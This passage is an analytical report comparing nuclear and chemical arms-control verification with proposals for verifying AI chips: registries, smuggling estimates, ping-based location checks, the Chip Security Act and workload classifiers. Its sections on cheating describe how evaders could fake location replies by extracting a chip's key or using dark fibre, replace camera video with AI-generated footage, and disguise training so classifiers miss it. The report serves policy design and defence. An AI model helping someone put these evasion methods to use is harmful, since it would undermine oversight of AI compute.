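|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 25,900 |

IAEA inspectors do similar calculations for fuel assemblies, but they have to check a larger share of the stock. A spent assembly from a common type of reactor contains 4 or 5 kg of plutonium, so two of them hold about a significant quantity. To have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that two are missing from a pond of 1,000, inspectors would have to check almost 780. A single chip is far less useful to a violator than a fuel assembly, and someone who wants to train a large model has to steal thousands. Sampling therefore suits chips well, at least against large-scale training. It would usually miss a group that only wants to run a stolen model on a few dozen chips.

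Sampling can also uncover altered chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail, including by imaging the circuits. If an attacker slips 1,000 altered chips into production, that rate gives a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. Testing three in 1,000 would raise the chance to 95 per cent. They also suggest assigning chips to customers at random, so that an attacker who corrupted one batch could not arrange to buy it.

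### How the count goes wrong

The arithmetic assumes that inspectors choose chips from a complete list, that the owner cannot predict the choice, and that the object in the rack is the chip on the list. People have allegedly exploited the last assumption already. In March 2026 US authorities arrested a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a server maker, and two colleagues. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the three allegedly sent Nvidia-equipped servers to China through Taiwan and south-east Asia between 2024 and 2025, using false documents, as well as dummy equipment to satisfy auditors. Reading the label on a server does not confirm what is inside. Switching the server on and requesting an attestation from each chip is safer, though the inspector must then be sure that the reply comes from that room.

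An owner with two data centres could also show inspectors the same chips twice by moving them from one to the other between visits. The IAEA deals with this by inspecting related sites at the same time or sealing items after counting them. Signals that let others estimate a chip's location would also help.

A shell company can declare real chips while hiding who really owns them. A registry may correctly record that a firm in Malaysia has 5,000 chips without revealing that a Chinese company pays its bills. In a second case from March 2026, prosecutors accused three people of ordering 750 servers worth about $170 million and signing false statements that the equipment was not for China. In the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors say the company that bought the servers had no capacity to store or use so many, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group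 that tracks the resources behind AI. A registrar would have noticed this by asking every large buyer for an electricity contract.

A single visit to the buyer is not enough. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation, but Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China, but they could also have been in transit or in storage, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none were smuggled. A registry that compared imports with the chips on site would show the same gap within weeks, and inspectors could then ask Megaspeed for the serial numbers.

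Chips are somewhat harder to count at the factory. A silicon wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100, and some always fail. If a factory reported that 70 per cent of 100,000 chips worked when the true figure was 75 per cent, it could hold back 5,000 working chips. Inspectors would have to count the rejects and watch them being destroyed, or check the output against other parts that each chip needs, such as its high-speed memory. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras in the factories, along with resident staff from each major bloc.

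A registry also needs an opening balance that includes the millions of chips companies sold before it existed. When South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, inspectors had to use years of old operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium it had made. Sales records for chips are more recent and probably better, but they identify only the first buyer.

### Traces of a secret nuclear programme

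A country can account for all its declared nuclear material and still have a weapons programme, as the case of Iraq showed in 1991. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and its declared material had passed inspection. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had also been trying to enrich uranium in secret, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly. Their job had been to check what Iraq declared, and they had little power to look elsewhere.

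The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that more than 140 states have brought into force. A state with a protocol must also declare its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle, its manufacture of centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples. The equivalent declaration for chips would cover chip factories and the machines inside them as well as the finished chips.

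Environmental sampling makes these visits much more effective. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the dust for uranium or plutonium particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Enrichment plants release tiny amounts of uranium gas, which reacts with moisture in the air and settles as particles that are very hard to remove completely. Each particle keeps the isotopic composition of the material it came from. If an operator says a plant has never enriched uranium beyond 5 per cent and the cloth picks up a particle enriched to 60 per cent, the operator has to explain where it came from.

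In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990. The IAEA's samples from the Yongbyon site indicated that it had separated plutonium in more than one year, but they could not show how much was missing from the declaration or where it was. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste stores. North Korea refused, and in March it announced for the first time that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal three months later.

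### Challenge inspections

The chemical treaty goes further on paper. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. By October 2025, more than 28 years after the treaty took effect, no member had requested such an inspection, though the OPCW continues to practise for them.

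Members have preferred asking each other questions to requesting a challenge inspection. A government that requests one may reveal what its spies know, looks foolish if inspectors find nothing, and can expect a request in return. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania, with support from Guinea-Bissau, used another article of the treaty to ask Sudan to clarify allegations of chemical weapons use, and the two sides began a dialogue. The OPCW's staff cannot start a case themselves. The IAEA is stronger in this respect because it can ask for a special inspection on its own initiative, as it did in North Korea.

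The unused power may still deter some violators, since nobody can be sure it will stay unused. But a regime for chips should not rely on a tool that works only when one government publicly accuses another. New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year without giving a reason, and both sides used them routinely until the pandemic. A similar annual quota for chips would make it much easier to inspect a suspicious warehouse.

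### Syria

Syria shows how long a secret stock can survive with inspectors in the country. It joined the chemical treaty in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Other states removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared, and in January 2016 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of the last declared weapons. But the OPCW could never confirm that Syria had declared everything, and it found in several cases that the Syrian armed forces had used chemical weapons after Syria joined the treaty.

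Inspectors had identified 26 problems with Syria's chemical weapons declaration since 2014, and by May 2026 they had settled only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions, but the inspectors did not know where to look until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities began to cooperate. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW now has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved.

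By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and received dozens of boxes of documents. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. That month, a team in the coastal and central regions found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and equipment. Some material may no longer be recoverable, since 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location in the Aleppo area. The Syrian army is investigating how they disappeared.

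In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council in September (United Nations (2026), *The situation in the Middle East*). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, which were empty but were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction it had verified since 2014. In early November a team identified what appears to be more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim (2026), *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). On 26 November Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW supervision, the agency also reported (Shatta (2026), *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*).

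For about eleven years, the inspectors could tell that the declaration was false but could not find most of what was missing, even though they were looking for bombs and production equipment and had laboratories that could identify traces of nerve agent. Inspectors looking for a hidden stock of chips would have even less evidence to help them.

### Looking for undeclared data centres

An inspector cannot tell by swabbing an empty warehouse whether it once held AI chips. But running chips use a lot of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling. The 32,000 needed to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would use about 45 megawatts, as much as nearly 40,000 American homes. A site of that size needs a substation, rows of cooling equipment and usually backup generators, and analysts can watch these appear in satellite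 images. Infrared cameras can detect the heat.

Smaller sites are much harder to notice. A thousand H100s use about 1.4 megawatts, which would not stand out at a medium-sized factory. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts. Better algorithms make detection harder still, because in two years 1,800 B200s using less than 4 megawatts might match what a 10²⁶-operation training run achieves today.

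Other industries also use a lot of power. An aluminium smelter may take several hundred megawatts, enough to hide a very large cluster next door. Even after analysts correctly identify a data centre, its power use does not show whether the computers are training a model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring gives false alarms. If a country had 5,000 large industrial sites and one secret data centre, a method that wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of the industrial sites would send inspectors to 50 of them.

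Power and heat are therefore better for choosing where to look than for proving a violation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would combine them with sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. The treaty would ban more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and use roughly 22 kilowatts, which is too little power for a satellite to detect. At that level, enforcement would depend almost entirely on records and informants.

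Purchase records may reveal more than heat does. C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, drew on Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 for its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). It concludes that China is still obtaining restricted chips through illicit channels, obscure vendor networks and gaps in the controls. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so buyers there have less reason to hide the paperwork, but such records would soon disappear under a treaty that China itself enforced.

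### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's estimate, the best currently available, is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In principle, 660,000 H100s could complete twenty training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time, but chips scattered among many buyers are of little use for such runs.

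Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One starts with the chips that indictments and press investigations say left legal channels, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts these for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales up the result to include undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, and the total depends heavily on this guess. In a simplified calculation where 130,000 of the alleged chips reached China, a detection rate of 25 per cent implies a total of 520,000, while 10 per cent implies 1.3 million and 80 per cent only about 160,000. Epoch AI's model gives a central figure of 530,000. Epoch AI bases the detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is reasonable but very indirect evidence.

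The other method starts from the market inside China. Reporters found dozens of vendors in 2024, and Epoch AI multiplies 38 to 150 vendors by 204 to 12,000 chips each per year, with wider ranges for 2025. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which brings the total to about 700,000. Epoch AI combines the two results, giving more weight to the one based on indictments.

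The two results are close but not fully independent, because some of the same cases appear in both. The broad agreement with earlier work also adds little confidence, because Epoch AI built its market model on a 2025 study by the think tank CNAS. That study estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000.

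Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged chips. If Megaspeed's missing 50,000 were found in a Malaysian warehouse, the documented total would fall by about 40 per cent. Epoch AI gives Megaspeed a wide range for this reason. Much of the uncertainty comes from the lack of a registry. If officials could compare a list of serial numbers with the chips on the racks, nobody would need to borrow a detection rate from tax research.

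## Checking where a chip is

A registry lists where each chip is supposed to be, but someone still has to check that it is there. Checking location is the first task for which the controlled item itself could provide evidence.

Satellite positioning works well in phones but is unreliable for checking where a chip is, because GPS signals barely penetrate buildings and an owner who wants to deceive a regulator can broadcast false ones next to the chip. The networks a chip connects to are also unreliable evidence of its location, because the owner can route its traffic through another country. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) distinguishes these methods from those based on delay, in which a trusted server times how long a chip takes to respond.

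### Turning a delay into a distance

Engineers call a short message that only asks for a reply a ping. Ping-based verification adds a signature to the reply:

1. A landmark server, meaning a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with the private key in its root of trust and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer, checks the signature and converts the delay into a distance.

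maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach a chip and return, or 5 each way, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. Regulators should probably use the larger figure, because microwave links carry signals through the air at nearly the full speed of light. Some stock traders already pay for these links to save a few milliseconds.

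A chip that replies quickly to a server must be near it, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, since the network may be congested or the owner may have delayed the reply on purpose. A server in Shanghai therefore cannot show that a chip is outside China. Regulators have to put servers in the countries where chips are allowed and require each chip to answer one of them quickly enough.

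What counts as quick enough depends on how far the server is from the border.

| Landmark server in | Approximate distance to mainland China or Hainan | Replies faster than this rule out China |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai | 2,300 km | 15 ms |
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 13 ms |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 5.5 ms |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 0.9 ms |

A reply takes longer than light would need to make the trip, because cables don't run straight, routers add delay and the chip takes time to sign its reply. Suppose a chip is a short drive from the server, the network takes 1.4 milliseconds and signing takes 3. The total of 4.4 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 660 km of the server. That rules out China if the server is in Singapore, but not if it is in Hanoi, because a chip in the Chinese cities of Nanning or Kunming could reply just as fast.

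The server can reduce the error by sending many challenges and keeping the fastest reply, since congestion only adds delay. The signing time remains, because it is about the same on every attempt. Subtracting a standard 3 milliseconds would be risky, because an owner who found a way to sign faster could keep the chip up to 450 km farther away than the server calculates. A safer design has the chip reply at once with a short value computed from a secret shared with the server, then sign a record of the exchange.

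Combining distance estimates from several servers also helps. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this approach and cites a method by Kohls and Diaz (2022) that searches for the position that best fits all the estimates. Their median error was under 100 km, accurate enough to identify the country in most places. An owner who adds delay selectively can push the best-fit estimate in the wrong direction, but the maximum distance set by each fast reply still holds. A regulator should therefore use the best fit to spot anomalies and the maximum distances to confirm that chips are where they are allowed to be.

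*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the precision of ping-based tracking relatively low. This matters little for a rule about which countries chips may be in, but more for a treaty that confines chips to particular buildings. A landmark inside the building could, however, measure a chip's location much more precisely.

### Ways to cheat

Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Johor, in southern Malaysia, to Shenzhen in China, and leaves a small computer behind to answer challenges in its place. The computer does not have the private key, so it has to forward each challenge to Shenzhen. The cities are about 2,600 km apart, so the round trip adds at least 17 milliseconds and the reply misses the 13-millisecond limit for Singapore. But if the smuggler extracts the key and copies it to the small computer, the replies arrive on time and the chip in Shenzhen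 can run unnoticed.

The method therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than they are with existing chips. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) looks for ways to tie a reply to a particular physical chip.

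Owners can also exploit a server that assumes ordinary internet speeds. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that dark fibre, spare cable that a customer can use privately, could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. If the server assumes 70 km per millisecond of round trip and a direct cable achieves 100, a chip 1,000 km away seems to be 700 km away. Using the speed of light in the calculation avoids this mistake but enlarges the area where the chip could be. An attacker who takes over a landmark server can also falsify the times. Avellar and Grunewald suggest registering each chip at a specific site and placing many landmarks near countries where diversion is likely.

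A smuggler can cheat most easily by disconnecting a chip from the landmarks and using it on a private network. The missing response would not prove smuggling, because a chip also doesn't respond if it has failed, is waiting in a warehouse or works in a data centre with no outside connection. Chips cannot respond during shipping either, so nobody would notice a theft on the way until the chip missed its first check.

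A regulator would then have to sort through the silent chips. Suppose companies have exported a million chips, smugglers have diverted 5,000 of them, and 2 per cent of the rest fail to respond in a given month. The regulator would have a list of about 24,900 silent chips, of which one in five is in the wrong place. That share is too low to justify accusing anyone, but checking chips from the list would be far more effective than checking chips from the whole million. Grouping the list by buyer would help further, because a company whose 2,000 chips have never responded is a much better lead than 2,000 silent chips scattered among many buyers.

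### Cameras that watch and chips that report

The IAEA checks the location of nuclear material with devices that it chooses and that are separate from the material. Its Next Generation Surveillance System puts cameras in housings that reveal tampering. Inspectors can also combine cameras with laser scanners that detect movement across an invisible boundary around an item. An operator who defeats a camera still has to get past the seals and the next measurement.

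Pings rely on the chip itself for evidence of its location, and the owner has the chip in the building for years. This saves money because nobody has to install or service equipment at each site. It also means that one successful attack on the chip's key lets a smuggler move the chip and fake its location.

A stolen chip can be easier to trace than stolen nuclear material. A camera may show a flask leaving a storage pond, but it cannot follow the flask. A chip keeps its key wherever it goes, so a landmark could identify it if a later buyer connected it, perhaps without knowing it was stolen. A careful smuggler would prevent this, but chips often pass through several people, some of whom may be less careful.

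American authorities have also secretly placed separate tracking devices in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought might go to China, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. These trackers cover the journey, when pings are useless, but a smuggler who finds one can leave it behind, for example in a warehouse in Malaysia.

Permanent cameras in data centres would be closer to nuclear practice. Avellar and Grunewald think they could work, but warn that an owner might replace the live video with AI-generated footage. They recommend cameras that hold their own cryptographic keys and are placed in view of one another, so that anyone who tampered with one would appear in another's footage. Such cameras would be sensible for the largest sites, but for a buyer with a few hundred chips in a rented room, pings are likely to be the only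 continuous check that anyone will pay for.

### How the methods compare

CSET's study, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, tests methods of locating chips against four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Feldgoise explained the results in an interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Only pings and physical inspections meet all four. None of the other methods is secure enough, and some are also not accurate or verifiable enough. Avellar and Grunewald rated several of the same methods for effectiveness and reached a different view of one.

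| Method | CSET | Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Pings | Meets all four criteria | High |
| Physical inspections | Meets all four criteria | High |
| Mail-in inspections | Falls short on security | High |
| Video inspections | Falls short on security | Medium |
| Inventory software | Falls short on security | Not rated |
| GPS and network-based location | Falls short on security | Not rated |

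In a mail-in inspection, officials pick a serial number at random and the owner must send in that chip. Avellar and Grunewald would give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver it to a nearby American embassy or similar office. They argue that the burden would be small because data centres already replace failed chips. At one American supercomputing centre, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent of 1,056 Nvidia chips a year.

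CSET's doubts about security seem justified. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a well-organised smuggler could return a single chip in time. A request for 200 chips at once would be much harder for a smuggler to meet, but it would also burden honest owners much more.

Physical inspections are also vulnerable to deception. Prosecutors say that the dummy servers in the Super Micro case carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet.

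CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of pings and inspections. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This strongly supports pings, but all the scenarios come from one model, and after a missed ping someone still has to find the chip and prove who moved it. CSET's summary of the study recommends adding a small number of physical inspections.

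The equipment itself is cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run, as cited by Avellar and Grunewald. For a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, compared with a purchase price of roughly $30,000. Those figures exclude the investigators who would follow up the leads. CSET calls the overall cost feasible but "non-trivial".

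CSET's support for location checks is more qualified than its ranking might suggest. It says the checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that they have significant shortcomings that have had too little attention. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. The goal is to find and break up large smuggling rings, which a system can do even if it misses many individual chips.

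CSET advises regulators to let companies choose among methods that meet the criteria at first, and to require a particular method only after a period of testing. It also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmark servers, while Avellar and Grunewald would leave that job to chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD. CSET's arrangement looks better because a chip maker, though it already has the keys and the engineers, would be checking on its own customers and might lose sales if it found a violation.

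### Nvidia's software

Developers have built a rudimentary version of ping-based verification for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The company plans to offer it first on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200.

Nvidia announced the wider product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could show which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

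The software is optional, so it is nearly useless against smugglers, who can decline to install it. But it does show that Nvidia can build the main components. An export control based on them would require making the check compulsory, protecting it from tampering by the owner, and comparing each answer with a registry. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that ping-based tracking was two to four years away. Avellar and Grunewald now think about one year would be enough.

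### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version in March 2026. In July, lawmakers took steps to add it and two other export measures to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

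The negotiated text of the fiscal 2027 defence bill includes the Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill on 9 December, and both chambers still had to vote on it, so the Act was not yet law.

The March version, which negotiators may since have changed, gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. Cotton's original bill allowed 180 days. The mechanism must make it possible, "to the maximum extent practicable", to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, using techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Pings, company attestations and on-site audits all qualify. Rehman notes that one mechanism is enough and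 that the department decides which one.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the bill, says the audit option protects data centres that operate offline. It also stresses that companies, rather than the government, would have to prove where their chips are. The original bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

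The requirement is to detect diversion, not to disable chips that end up in the wrong country. In its answer to critics, the Center for AI Safety says that ping-based verification creates neither backdoors nor kill switches. Officials who found a diverted chip would still have to recover it or punish someone. Designing chips so that they could be disabled would be a separate and more contentious step.

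The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

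Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone is weak evidence that pings are feasible. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own product are better evidence. The Act also accepts on-site audits, which companies and governments already carry out, so "infeasible" is an odd description of it. "Untested" is more reasonable, because the prototype and Nvidia's optional product show only that a chip can report its location when its owner cooperates. They do not show how the system would perform against an owner who has thousands of smuggled chips and a good reason to attack it.

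R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) makes another criticism, that tracking mechanisms would create new security risks. It also argues that putting the Act in the defence bill has cut short the debate about these risks. The Center for AI Safety replies that pings reveal only an approximate region, and that companies such as Nvidia already collect more revealing data about their customers. This reply addresses privacy well but security only partly, because a flaw in the code that handles the pings could let an attacker in even if the location data were worthless.

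Designers could reduce the privacy problem further. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that a guarantee processor itself contact the landmark, without identifying its chip. The processor could then work out its location and sign a statement that it is in an allowed area, without disclosing where. A regulator would still get the information the export rule requires, but a hacker who broke into the landmark server would not find the locations of all the data centres.

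The Tech Policy Press article *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the original bill did not match how companies build, deploy and move chips. Resales and repairs would indeed cause false alarms unless owners reported them promptly, which is another reason to connect the pings to a registry.

Rehman has the opposite worry, that the Act may require too little. The March text specifies "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. If the Commerce Department accepted visits announced in advance, exporters could comply without any chip sending a signal, and a smuggler would have time to borrow chips or set up dummy servers before the auditors arrived.

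## Checking what the material or chip is used for

A data centre may hold exactly the declared chips, in the right building, and still be training a model that its government has promised not to train. An enrichment plant with the declared number of centrifuges may likewise be making bomb material, but inspectors can measure the uranium to find out how far the plant has enriched it.

### Reading the enrichment level

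Uranium-235 emits gamma rays with an energy of about 186 kiloelectronvolts, and uranium-238 emits none at that energy. An inspector points a detector at a container and counts the rays. Uranium absorbs them so strongly that only those from an outer layer escape, a few millimetres deep in the case of metal. If the container holds more than that, extra uranium does not change the count, which then depends only on the enrichment level:

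enrichment = reference enrichment × (count rate of the item ÷ count rate of the reference)

If a reference sample of uranium enriched to 3 per cent gives 300 counts a second and a container gives 500, the uranium in the container is enriched to 5 per cent. The container's steel wall absorbs some of the gamma rays, so inspectors measure its thickness with ultrasound and correct for the absorption.

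To measure enrichment more exactly, inspectors send a few grams of the material to a laboratory. A mass spectrometer gives the uranium atoms an electric charge and passes them through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply. Counting the atoms on each path gives the enrichment to about one part in a thousand. A portable detector may be several per cent out, but it takes minutes, while the laboratory may take weeks. At Iran's Natanz plant, the IAEA also used a monitor that continuously measured the enrichment of the gas in the pipes, to check that the plant kept to the 3.67 per cent limit in the 2015 nuclear deal.

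Inspectors can also use physical evidence to check finished weapons. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had a similar first stage and came from the same factory at Votkinsk. American inspectors there used an industrial X-ray machine to confirm that the factory was producing only the permitted missile (Glaser, 2024, *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification*).

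The enrichment level of uranium shows how far its owner still is from bomb material, which is usually what other governments most want to know. But none of these measurements reveals what the owner intends. Uranium enriched to 4 per cent, for example, may be meant for a reactor or for further enrichment.

### Managed access in chemical plants

Chemical inspectors can also test the product, but a sample may reveal a secret catalyst or an unpatented drug. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through managed access, which lets the inspected side limit what inspectors see as long as the inspectors can still check compliance. Staff may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers, and ask inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of touring them all. If staff keep a room closed, they must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing forbidden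 is happening in it.

Sampling follows the same principle. Plant staff draw the sample while inspectors watch. A gas chromatograph separates the mixture, and a mass spectrometer breaks each component into fragments whose pattern identifies it. Software then compares the patterns with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty. In its restricted mode, the software displays only the matches, so inspectors learn whether the sample contains a nerve agent or one of its breakdown products, but not what else is in it. The treaty sets out managed access mainly for challenge inspections, but inspectors can also use the restricted analysis on ordinary visits to industry.

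Traces of chemical weapons can last for years. Iraqi aircraft bombed the Kurdish village of Birjinni in August 1988, and British chemists found breakdown products of sarin in soil that investigators collected there in 1992.

### What a computation leaves behind

A finished computation leaves no comparable residue. The next program overwrites the chip's memory, and a chip that has trained a forbidden model is physically the same as one that has answered customers' questions. The model's weights still exist, but the owner can copy them onto a few disks and take them elsewhere. Inspectors therefore have to collect evidence while the chips are working or rely on the owner's records.

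*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to check that the declared work took place as described and that the same chips did no other work. Forged records could undermine the first check. The second is needed because even an accurate record of one training run doesn't show whether the same machines did another run at night. The paper limits its proposals to the use of thousands of chips for several months, so that smaller users can be left alone.

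### Logs, power and network patterns

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network traffic the chips use. A regulator could look for AI training in these records without seeing any of the customer's models or data. Ansari reports that classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories, have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. The classifiers used power and network traffic for whole clusters, and processor and memory activity for individual machines. Their examples came from collections such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which records ordinary jobs on a university computing system.

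Those users had no reason to disguise their work. An evader could obtain a similar classifier, test different disguises against it and use whichever one worked. The evader might pause training at irregular intervals, fill the gaps with useless calculations, or mix training with customers' requests on the same machines. Each of these tricks wastes computing power. Ansari found no systematic test of how well the classifiers detect training disguised in these ways, so it is unclear whether an evader would lose 5 per cent of the chips' output or half of it.

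Training has also become harder to tell apart from ordinary use. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which they have a model generate many answers and then adjust its weights according to how good the answers were. Much of that work looks like serving customers because the chips do nearly the same calculations.

Even a classifier that is 95 per cent accurate would produce many false alarms, so an alarm, like a missed location check, would only be a reason to investigate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 large jobs are forbidden training runs, and the classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of the forbidden runs and 95 per cent of the permitted jobs. It flags 19 forbidden runs and 49 permitted jobs, so only 28 per cent of its alarms are correct.

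The size of a computing job is a better clue to its purpose with commercial customers than with states. Few customers rent thousands of chips for weeks, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a state is in effect the only customer of its own data centres and can split a large job into small ones that look harmless. The same study considers restricting the network between chips to make training difficult. When a model is spread over several chips, answering a question sends data forwards from the early layers to the later ones, while training also sends corrections backwards. Equipment that let data through in only one direction would therefore allow the model to answer questions but obstruct training. This would probably require custom hardware, and the study found it unclear how easily an owner could get round the restriction.

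Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors use power meters to estimate how much computation the chips did in total, rather than guess the type of work, and compare this with the declared amount. This resembles nuclear material accountancy and has a similar problem, because even a small discrepancy can matter. If 32,000 H100s run for 90 days and the declared work accounts for only 80 per cent of their activity, the rest is enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the European threshold. An owner could also exaggerate how much computation the declared work needed, by declaring deliberately inefficient code that supposedly took all 90 days. Inspectors would therefore need a good estimate of how fast a competent engineer could have done the same work, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

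### A chip's signature on its own work

A chip could instead sign a statement about what it has done. Nvidia's data-centre chips already have some of the necessary parts, because they support confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company that operates the server. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's version of attestation. The chip computes its signing key from measurements of its firmware and a secret fused into its circuits, so different firmware gives a different key. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from that key to Nvidia's root certificate.

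The inspector learns which software is on the chip without reading the owner's data. But as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the signature covers the software loaded at launch. Developers use general tools such as PyTorch both to train and to run models, and a tool's fingerprint is the same in either case. Nvidia's documentation presents attestation as proof that a chip is genuine and runs authentic firmware, which is much less than a treaty would require.

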